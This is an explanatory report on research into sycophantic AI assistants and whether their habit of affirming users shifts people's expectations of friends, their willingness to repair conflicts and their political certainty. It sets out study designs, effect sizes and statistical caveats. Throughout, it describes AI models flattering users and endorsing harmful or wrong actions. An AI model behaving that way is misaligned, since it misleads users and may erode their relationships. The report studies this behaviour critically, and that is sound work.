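# Do agreeable AI assistants change what people expect of one another? How to measure it, and what the disputes over media effects teach

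## What is the claim that agreeable AI changes what people expect of each other?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to what users type. People bring them quarrels, break-ups and career worries as well as factual questions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and another in which nearly half of adults under thirty had asked an AI for relationship advice.

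AI assistants tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training. Companies tune their models on people's ratings of sample replies, and raters often favour replies that agree with them. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that the models then learn to reassure users and avoid open disagreement.

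Some psychologists and computer scientists suspect that agreement from AI assistants affects how users deal with other people. In their account, an assistant repeatedly affirms a user, who comes to treat affirmation as the normal response to a problem or an opinion. The user then finds friends, relatives and strangers, who affirm less, more difficult than before, or treats them worse. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. For instance, a user may discount flattery from a machine, or may come to expect it only from machines.

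In this report, a sycophantic AI is one that affirms the user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. In an experiment, the term refers to the version that researchers built to do this. Experimenters compare it with a neutral AI, which takes no side, or with a challenging AI, which questions the user's view. An AI can affirm users even while disagreeing with what they say. Earlier research mostly checked whether models went along with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues point out that if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters the user. They use the term social sycophancy for the wider pattern of affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image.

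### What might change in the user

Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother about who should look after their mother at Christmas. She describes the quarrel to a sycophantic AI, which tells her that she acted reasonably. She may simply become surer that she was right about Christmas. Any persuasive adviser could change her opinion about one dispute in this way.

The claim about human relations requires a broader change. Her social expectations, or what she expects of other people in conversation, may shift, such as how much effort she thinks it will take to make a friend understand her. Her tolerance of disagreement may fall, making her less willing to stay in a conversation with someone who disagrees, or to think well of it, even if that person is a colleague who has never heard of the quarrel. Or she may lose some of her conflict skill, meaning what she can do in a real dispute, such as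 seeing the other side, apologising and agreeing on terms, rather than what she says she would do.

People often confuse what someone expects of others with how well they handle conflict, but the two can easily differ. Someone may find friends tiresome after a week of chatbot sympathy and still apologise well when it matters, while someone else may enjoy an argument but be very bad at ending one.

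The changed opinion causes the most confusion. When Cheng and colleagues had people discuss conflicts with a sycophantic AI, those people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Both findings concern the dispute each person had just discussed. A woman who now believes she did nothing wrong has little reason to apologise, but we can't infer from this what she expects of other people or whether she can settle the next quarrel.

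Some evidence suggests that people's expectations of those close to them can change without a change in how they judge the other party to a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by someone close to them than people who had talked to a neutral AI did. In a separate study of 1,099 people, they found no such difference in how much participants blamed the other party to a conflict or took that party's perspective. This null result does not prove that there was no effect, but it makes it harder to explain the shift in expectations as a grudge left over from one dispute.

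### How often do assistants affirm their users?

The evidence is strongest for the start of the chain. In the first study of their *Science* article, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models and measured the "action endorsement rate", which is the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or proposed, counting only replies that clearly took a position. Another language model sorted the replies, and human annotators checked a sample of its labels.

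| Prompts | Number | People endorsed | Models endorsed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posts to a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal actions | 6,560 | no human figure | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues sum this up by saying that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models 87%, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore endorsed the user about 2.2 times as often as people did, whereas a 49% relative increase would have raised the rate from 39% to only 58%. The 49 matches the average of 48, 51 and 47 across the three sets of prompts, although the last set has no human figure to subtract.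 Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) applies the figure only to the advice and Reddit prompts, where the average gap is much the same.

The size of the gap also depends on which replies one counts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the counts for each model in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On the advice questions, they left out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done, because their annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. This was reasonable, but it excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. Counting all replies, the average model explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, and people did so about 12% of the time. That is still about twice as often, but the gap falls from 48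 percentage points to 13, and the rates for two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, are no longer clearly higher than the human rate.

The comparison also depends on which humans are used. The human rate for the Reddit forum is zero because the researchers kept only posts whose top comment blamed the writer. A fresh group of people would surely find some of those writers not at fault. Strangers wrote all the human replies to the advice questions. Almost all of these were highly rated Reddit comments, and a few dozen came from newspaper-style advice columnists.

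Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that such baselines may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) that the pattern held when they used paid online workers as the baseline instead. They granted that any single baseline is imperfect, and that nobody yet knows whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

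That unknown matters a good deal for a claim about expectations, because users would be comparing their friends with the assistant. If friends already take their side most of the time, the assistant offers little that is new.

The models are also getting old. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, sixteen to twenty-one months before December 2026. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, three Llama models from Meta, two Mistral models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. The big American developers have since moved on to later generations. Rates also varied widely between the models tested, with DeepSeek-V3 endorsing 71% of the harmful statements and Qwen2.5-7B 22%. Developers can also reduce the tendency. The Stanford team found that just having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more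 critical. The study therefore establishes that widely used assistants affirmed people far more than strangers did in mid-2025, but not how often an assistant that someone opens today would do so.

### How agreement could reach other people

If assistants affirm their users more than other people would, this might affect human relationships through several mechanisms, and the predicted outcome depends on the mechanism.

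One possible mechanism is comparison with an easier partner. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding from an AI can raise the standard by which people judge their human relationships. This can happen without their friends getting worse or their own social skills declining. Satisfaction with other people should then fall even among users who see them as often as before, and fall most among those whose AI came closest to matching their friends at making them feel understood. A new standard can form quickly, so the effect should appear within a few weeks. It should also weaken once people stop using the AI, though there is little basis for saying how fast.

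Displacement, by contrast, happens when time with AI replaces time with other people. Cheng and colleagues list as a risk that repeated use of AI may take the place of human relationships, since people already disclose some things to AI more readily than to each other. Agreeableness matters here mainly because it leads people to use AI more. A neutral AI that people used just as much would do just as much damage. Displacement would show up as fewer or shorter conversations with other people. If users grow less satisfied with their friends but spend as many hours with them, displacement doesn't explain the change.

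Myra Cheng told Stanford she worries that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations." She added that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with others, and that some friction is good for a relationship. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, took up the theme in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the article by Cheng and colleagues. In the abstract, she writes that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviours. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry stressed that the flattery builds up with use and feels good, and that people are not really aware of the danger.

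The argument for friction is that people seek advice partly to learn what they have missed, and a friend who objects may point it out when a flatterer will not. This assumes that the avoided conversation would have taught something, but many quarrels teach nobody anything, and a friend who disagrees may be wrong. If agreeable AI nonetheless affects people by depriving them of practice at disagreement, their skill at handling conflict should decline slowly, over months or years, chiefly among those who let an AI stand in for hard conversations. Adolescents would be the first group to study, because they are still learning how to have such conversations. A questionnaire after three weeks would probably miss the decline. An AI that challenges its users might even help, since it would give them practice at handling disagreement.

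Gu and colleagues emphasize habit. They coined the term "norm leakage" for the carry-over of communicative habits from exchanges with AI to exchanges with people. (Carry-over, more generally, is any change in how someone treats or judges people that dealing with an AI system causes.) They argue that when an assistant obeys blunt commands without complaint, the lack of any bad consequence reinforces the user's bluntness. Sycophancy strengthens the effect because the user keeps dealing with a capable partner that almost never resists. The user may then find resistance from people abnormal or frustrating, and so become less tolerant of it. If Gu and colleagues are right, the change should show in how people address and judge strangers, and it should grow with use.

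Their best evidence is an experiment by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants, who all talked to GPT-4. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI made more demands, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. This supports the idea that the effects of talking to AI carry over to people, but not that agreeableness causes them, because the experimenters varied only who participants thought they were talking to.

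Guingrich and Graziano (2025) propose a different theory of carry-over in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. In their theory, users who see a humanlike mind in a chatbot draw on the same mental habits they use with people, so the more human it seems, the more carries over. This seems to conflict with the result from Tey and colleagues, where believing that the partner was a machine led to harsher judgments. Both could be true if thinking of the partner as a machine makes people curt, and thinking of it as humanlike makes them carry that curtness over to other people. But then a reminder that "this is an AI", which Gu and colleagues recommend, could make people either more or less curt with each other.

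### Reasons to expect no harm, or some good

Practice with an AI could also improve people's social skills. Gu and colleagues allow that some users may rehearse patience or empathy with an AI, and that some systems already model politeness and perspective-taking. Freeland Fisher, in *Two truths and a lie about prosocial AI*, describes Goldi, a bot that lets job seekers practise telling their stories before they meet people in their field. The example comes without evidence that the design works, but it shows that rehearsal requires the AI to prepare the user for a human conversation that then takes place. On this view, conflict skill should rise with use, provided that the AI does more than praise the user.

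Affirmation might also do good. Ibrahim and colleagues note that feeling understood and supported by other people is associated with benefits for how people see themselves and their relationships. If support from an AI works like support from a friend, someone who has vented to a sycophantic AI might go back to her brother calmer and more generous. Gu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which two weeks with Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced symptoms of depression more than information alone did. But this therapy asks patients to question their own thoughts, so the trial is poor evidence that simple agreement helps.

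Agreeable AI may also have little effect on what people expect of each other. People already speak differently to a toddler, a judge and a dog without confusing the three, and they may learn to treat an assistant differently too. Gu and colleagues concede that habits formed with AI may not carry over to dealings with people, particularly in close or high-stakes relationships, and say it is unknown how long any effect would last.

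### How to read the numbers

Researchers mostly test such accounts with random assignment, in which chance decides who talks to which AI. Lonely people may both seek out agreeable chatbots and be dissatisfied with their friends, so a survey could find a correlation between the two even if neither causes the other. Random assignment spreads lonely people roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference that appears afterwards suggests that the AI had an effect.

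A confidence interval shows how much chance might have affected a result. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI moved people 1.03 points further towards "in the right" on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.26. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Zero lies well outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. The interval accounts only for chance error, so it would be just as narrow if the comparison group were badly chosen.

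Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their social interactions. The group with the sycophantic AI averaged 5.51 out of 7, and the group with the neutral AI averaged 5.70. To compare results from studies that use different scales, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Here the difference is 0.19 and the standard deviation implied by their figures is about 0.95, so *d* is 0.20, which is small by convention. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had the neutral AI would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

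Much research on older media, including the long dispute over violent video games, instead reports a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). An *r* of 0.10 therefore gives a *d* of 0.20/√0.99, or about 0.20. This means that an *r* of 0.10 in a paper on games and a *d* of 0.20 in a paper on chatbots describe effects of about the same size, even though one number is half the other.

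Researchers who measure a dozen outcomes can usually find one that changed, and can then write as if they had set out to test it. Preregistration guards against this by having them file a dated public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Guingrich and Graziano preregistered seven hypotheses, including that their chatbot would be no more habit-forming than word games. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so their *d* of 0.20 deserves somewhat less weight than the same result for a main hypothesis.

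## What have experiments with a single conversation found?

In most experiments on sycophantic AI, people discuss a problem with an AI once, or read its reply to one, and then answer questions about themselves and others. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, numbered 2a, 2b and 3, for their *Science* article, with 2,405 participants in the United States. Study 1 was the comparison between models and human advisers.

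### Who was right in a quarrel

In studies 2a and 2b, participants read about a dispute and imagined that it was theirs. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the disputes came from four Reddit posts in which the top comment blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. The posts dealt with relatives, shared housing, childcare and social expectations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of two replies. One was GPT-4o's own reply, which took the participant's side. The other was a version that GPT-4o had rewritten, using the commenter's arguments, to tell the participant that they were in the wrong.

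Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, on a seven-point scale, how right or wrong they had been. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of these last three ratings measured willingness to repair the relationship.

Study 3 used real disputes. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept those who remembered a quarrel very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or meddling in someone else's business. The final 800 participants discussed their quarrel for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

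The table shows how far ratings after the sycophantic AI differed from ratings after the disapproving one, in points on the seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined dispute, one written reply | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined dispute, one written reply | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
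| 3 | 800 | Own past dispute, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The differences get smaller from one study to the next, but this doesn't show that the effect fades steadily as the setting becomes more realistic, because only study 3 was more realistic than the others. Study 2b reused the scenarios from 2a and the more impersonal of its replies, and changed little except whom participants believed had written them. Its estimate for feeling in the right was still half a point lower than 2a's, and the estimate fell by the same amount again in study 3.

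Even so, the effects were much smaller in the live experiment than in the imagined disputes. In studies 2a and 2b, which used imagined disputes, the effects averaged 1.81 points for feeling in the right and 1.19 for repair. In study 3, the live experiment, they were 43% and 59% smaller.

This may be because someone who imagines being a stranger on Reddit has read only a few paragraphs about the quarrel. One confident reply can convince them, and may also hint at the answer the researchers expect. People remember far more about their own quarrels. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report imply that people who had talked to the disapproving AI in study 3 still put themselves at about 4.2 out of 7, near the middle of the scale, while those who read the disapproving reply in study 2a put themselves at about 3.3. Either people resisted a critic who knew less about the quarrel than they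 did, or their quarrels were less one-sided, since the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. Some of the quarrels may also have ended long before, which would leave little to repair whatever the AI said.

In study 3, people's sense of being in the right changed more than their willingness to repair the relationship. If the two groups were of equal size, the confidence intervals imply a *d* of about 0.63 for the first and about 0.26 for the second. Willingness to repair matters more for human relationships, but the study measured what people said they should do rather than what they did.

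The New York Times' *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) describes a participant who told the AI about a fight with his partner over whether he should have talked to his ex-girlfriend. He first admitted that he might be playing down her feelings. A few messages later he had decided that she was in the wrong and that her anger was a red flag. Pranav Khadpe, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that "everyone is susceptible," but the data support a weaker claim. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and personality, although in study 2a the agreeable reply had more influence on people who already thought well of AI. But an average difference can arise even if many people do not respond at all. With a *d* of 0.63, a random person from the sycophantic group would feel more in the right than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time.

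### What people wrote to the other person

Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages that participants wrote in the imagined disputes. They found that 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. Participants in study 3 wrote only about their impression of the AI.

The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered ratings. Its advantage is that participants had to write an apology themselves, whereas agreeing that "I should apologize" takes one click. But apologising to an imaginary person has no real consequences. The letters would be better evidence of conflict skill if the researchers had looked only at the people who apologised and scored how well they did it.

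### Does it matter who gives the advice, or how warmly?

In study 2b, agreeable replies changed participants' view of the dispute by about as much when they were told that an AI had written them as when they were told that a person had. AI had written all of the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice as better. The gap was largest for moral trust, at 1.09 points. With a sample of 801, the study could have missed a reduction of a few tenths of a point in the effect of replies labelled as AI, but there was no sign of a large one.

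This result also suggests that agreement can have this effect when it comes from a person. A flattering friend could presumably change someone's view of a quarrel just as much. If AI assistants pose a special problem, it is because they agree more often than people do and are always available.

In study 2a, the researchers varied the tone instead. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the same content. This made no detectable difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

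In July 2026, *Science* published Shaoshuai Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng wrote that the experiments "establish a causal link" between how developers align their models and how people then behave. As Simanaitis quotes him, he worried that making assistants less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less useful. Cheng and colleagues agreed that researchers need to separate the role of emotional validation from that of perceived authority. They cited study 2a on validation and study 2b on authority.

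Study 2a answers only part of this. It tested friendly replies that told people they were wrong, but these differed from the colder replies only in tone. Emotional validation is a matter of content. An adviser can tell a woman that anyone in her position would have been hurt, and then tell her that she owes her brother an apology. The study did not test whether sympathy for the user's feelings does any harm when it comes without approval of the user's actions.

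Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable reply had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. But they measured this impression rather than assigning it at random, so participants may have believed the reply because it seemed objective, or called it objective because they had come to believe it.

### What people expect of those close to them

Ibrahim and colleagues designed their experiments to study what people expect of their friends and family. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both projects, and both teams used versions of GPT-4o and recruited participants through the website Prolific. But Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, rather than with a disapproving one.

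In study 1, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They rated how important various kinds of support would be if they talked it over, either with someone close to them or with an AI. In study 2, another 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, and rated how much of each kind of support it had given them. The table gives both sets of differences as Cohen's *d*.

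| Kind of support | Wanted more from someone close than from an AI (study 1) | Received more from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral AI (study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

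Sycophancy therefore adds most to what people look to friends and family for, and almost nothing to the information they get. This makes it plausible that users would compare a sycophantic AI with their friends, but it does not show that the AI matched those friends, because nobody in study 2 rated a conversation with a friend.

Study 3 tested whether such a conversation changes what people expect. Each of 592 participants named the person they would normally take their problem to, discussed the problem with one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation about it with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18, *p* = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26, *p* = 0.002). Both effects were slightly larger when the person they had named was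 a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

The first result is the most direct evidence so far that one conversation can change a social expectation, but it is fragile. With 592 people, a *d* of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.34, so the true effect could be close to zero or modest. Participants also made their predictions about one person and one problem, right after the AI conversation. Any easy conversation, even with a sympathetic sister, might for an hour or so make the next one seem like hard work. Nobody checked whether the predictions came true, and someone who expects a tiring talk with a friend may find that the friend understands her well.

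The feeling of having talked enough could matter more in practice, since it might stop people from calling the friend at all. Whether that is a loss depends on the problem. Someone who has just decided to leave her husband probably needs a second conversation, while someone who has decided what to do about a noisy neighbour may not.

### A null result on blame

In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether users come away thinking worse of the person they complained about. They found no difference in blame or perspective-taking between users who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI and those who had one with a neutral AI.

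This null result deserves as much weight as the positive ones. It comes from the most direct test of whether agreement from an AI turns people against those they quarrel with, and that test used nearly twice as many people as the study of expected effort. An experiment with 1,099 people in two equal groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.17. It would almost certainly detect a *d* of 0.26, the size of the effect on willingness to repair in the live study by Cheng and colleagues.

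One team found that sycophantic AI makes people more self-righteous about a conflict, and the other found that it doesn't change their view of the other party. These findings seem to conflict, most likely because the teams compared sycophantic AI with different things. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the comparison group talked to an AI that condemned what they had done. The difference of 1.03 points could therefore come from the sycophantic AI making people feel more in the right, the disapproving AI making them feel less so, or both. If the disapproving AI caused most of the difference, a neutral AI would produce nearly the same ratings as a sycophantic one, and both findings could be correct.

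Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this reading. They had no neutral condition, and they explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If so, Ibrahim and colleagues were comparing strong approval with what many participants may have seen as mild approval, although they used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral AI's replies.

Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other party. A woman can become surer that she was entitled to stay at home for Christmas without blaming her brother more for being upset. But in most quarrels, people who feel less at fault probably blame the other side more, so I expect the two measures to be somewhat correlated.

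An experiment that included all three versions and asked both sets of questions would settle the matter. Until then, the two results together support a narrower conclusion than either study's main claim. People told they were right end up less contrite than people told they were wrong, but there is no good evidence yet that agreement makes them think worse of the other party than an even-handed reply would.

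### Which AI people prefer, and which makes them think

Hall and Hart compared three chatbots in an experiment with 438 people, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), participants picked a relationship issue that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions.

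People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart take the longer, deeper replies as a sign of greater mental effort. These results fit the idea that friction is useful, but people also write at length when defending themselves, and they can feel they have learned something when they haven't.

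The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects on enjoyment and mental effort as the validating one. This makes the experiments with specially built sycophantic versions more relevant to everyday use. It also means that an experimenter who compared a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one might find little difference and wrongly conclude that sycophancy is harmless.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested preference more directly in their study 5. In it, 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order, and then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say they did so because it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful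 advice.

The conversations lasted only three turns each, so the study measures a first impression. A large minority, 45.4%, also preferred one of the other two. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that users would avoid sycophancy if companies gave them the choice. It doesn't show whether those users expect their friends to behave the same way.

### Political opinions and other decisions

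*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence outside personal quarrels. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first gave their opinion on an issue such as gun control and said how certain they were, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one kind of chatbot.

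Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect on self-ratings when they compared sycophantic with neutral AI over three weeks.

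Rathje and colleagues found that the chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, whereas people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. If that holds for personal advice too, Meng's worry about losing empathy is less serious than it looks, because a developer could keep the warmth and add the missing facts, such as how the quarrel probably looked to the brother.

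Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The experiments did not test whether participants went on to judge people in the same way. Someone who did would regard every critic as prejudiced, and so would tolerate disagreement less.

By contrast, in an experiment with 1,500 people, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts the researchers surveyed in advance had not predicted. The model was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and offered more considerations in favour of what they already leaned towards. The experiment covered 30 decision settings from economics and the social sciences. Human Progress reprints its abstract from SSRN, an online repository for research papers.

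These findings may be compatible. An assistant can favour the user's side and still mention objections she had not thought of, and those objections may influence her more than the flattery. A chatbot built to agree may leave them out, and Rathje and colleagues attribute the more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts. On this account, the harm a sycophantic AI does depends less on its praise than on whether it also gives the other side. This fits the live study by Cheng and colleagues, in which the sycophantic AI raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.

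### Disputes, expectations and skill

Most of these findings concern a single dispute or opinion. This is true of the ratings and letters that Cheng and colleagues collected, the political attitudes that Rathje and colleagues measured, and the null result on blame. In each case, researchers asked people about the kind of matter they had just read about or discussed. To show a broader change in how people treat each other, they would have had to include a second quarrel, with someone not mentioned to the AI.

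Only study 3 by Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people expect of another person, and it found a small effect for one named person and one problem. The findings on trust, enjoyment and choice are about the AI. They help explain why people might keep using a sycophantic assistant, which could give a small effect time to grow, but they are not evidence that it does. No participant had to deal with a person who disagreed with them, so the experiments did not test tolerance of disagreement.

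These experiments did not test conflict skill either. The letters and the questions about perspective-taking come closest, but people who do not apologise may still know how to. To test skill, researchers would need to put people who had used different AIs into a new dispute with a real person. Observers who did not know which AI each person had used would then judge how well they handled it.

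## What have experiments lasting several weeks found?

A small change in what someone expects after one conversation with an AI could fade by the next morning or grow with each further conversation. To find out which, researchers have to study repeated use. Several teams have done so since 2025, usually for three to six weeks. Most varied something other than agreement, such as how friendly the AI was or how much it knew about the user. Only study 4 by Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy itself.

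### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 adults who matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging AI, or to no AI at all. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, and the AI had no access to earlier conversations. The group without AI only filled in surveys at the start and the end.

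Participants picked their topics from 16 prompts, each about something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Sycophancy is more likely to matter in these conversations than in one about planning a birthday party, where a sycophantic AI and a neutral one would give much the same advice. Most people presumably ask AI ordinary questions like that too, so the same number of everyday conversations would probably have a smaller effect.

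The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. The primary outcomes are the ones the researchers chose in advance as the main tests of their hypotheses.

| Outcome | Primary? | Sycophantic minus neutral (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for AI advice relative to advice from close friends and family | Yes | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.08 | 0.295 |
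| Intellectual humility | Yes | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Self-enhancement: rating oneself above the average person | Yes | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Self-enhancement: rating oneself above people one knows | Yes | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | No | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | No | −0.03 | 0.719 |

Of the primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice clearly changed. People in both groups still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. This is a change in where people would take a problem, and someone can consult an AI more often without expecting more or less of her friends.

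The difference in preference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The trial shows that the effect persists while people keep using the AI, but gives little reason to think it grows.

The lower satisfaction is more directly relevant to the claim about human relationships. With about 340 people in each group, a *d* of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted the *p*-value for comparing the sycophantic group with more than one other group, but not for the number of outcomes they measured. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result is best treated as a good hypothesis for the next trial. It also doesn't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it.

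In the comparison account, effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard for friends, so one might expect people to feel less understood by their friends. The trial found no detectable drop in how understood people felt by others, which fits the account poorly. But the confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.07, so the trial could easily have missed a drop as large as the one in satisfaction.

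Displacement, the idea that time with an AI replaces time with people, is a weaker explanation. Participants with the sycophantic AI reported spending as much time with other people as those with the neutral AI, so lost time can't explain their lower satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the shift was perceptual rather than behavioural. That goes too far, because people can spend the same amount of time together but treat each other differently.

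There is some reason to think that behaviour might have changed. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the advice and found that the sycophantic AI's advice was less prosocial and more self-focused than that of the other AIs. Participants also reported stronger intentions to act on it. For example, a woman whose AI tells her to skip Christmas with her family may do so, and then have a miserable phone call with her brother. Her satisfaction would fall because the relationship had got worse, even if her expectations had stayed the same. A questionnaire about satisfaction can't distinguish this from a rise in her expectations.

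After each conversation, participants who had used the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more certain of their views than those who had used the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than those who had used the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found between agreement and disapproval in single conversations came from the disapproval.

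The effects on the primary outcomes were no larger among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI advice. The three kinds of AI did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. Dropout is unlikely to explain the results, since it was similar across the three AI groups, at about 16% overall.

### Departures from the plan, and the size of *d*

Ibrahim and colleagues list several departures from their preregistered analysis. They had planned to adjust every main model for participants' answers at the start of the study. They omitted this adjustment when analyzing the preference for AI advice, because the opening survey asked about AI chatbots in general and the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. They reached an equivalent conclusion with the adjustment restored, so this departure seems harmless.

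They had also planned to use a model that gave each person their own average level and their own trend over time. If that model could not be fitted, the preregistration allowed a simpler one, with individual levels but a common trend within each group. All the weekly results come from the simpler model. If people's trends differ, it tends to make estimates of change over time look too precise. This matters less for the main results, which concern the average difference between groups.

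The preregistration did not specify how to calculate Cohen's *d*, and the researchers used two methods. For outcomes measured once, they divided the difference between groups by the standard deviation of people's answers. For outcomes measured repeatedly, which appear to include satisfaction, they averaged each person's answers and divided the difference by the standard deviation of those averages.

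Averages vary less than single answers because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. Suppose lasting differences between people have a variance of *B*, and each week's answer adds random variation with a variance of *W*. The standard deviation is then √(*B* + *W*) for single answers and √(*B* + *W*/*k*) for averages over *k* weeks. If *B* is 0.6, *W* is 0.4 and there are three weeks, these are 1.00 and 0.86. A difference of 0.17 points between groups then gives a *d* of 0.17 when divided by the standard deviation of single answers, which is the usual method, and 0.20 when divided by that of averages.

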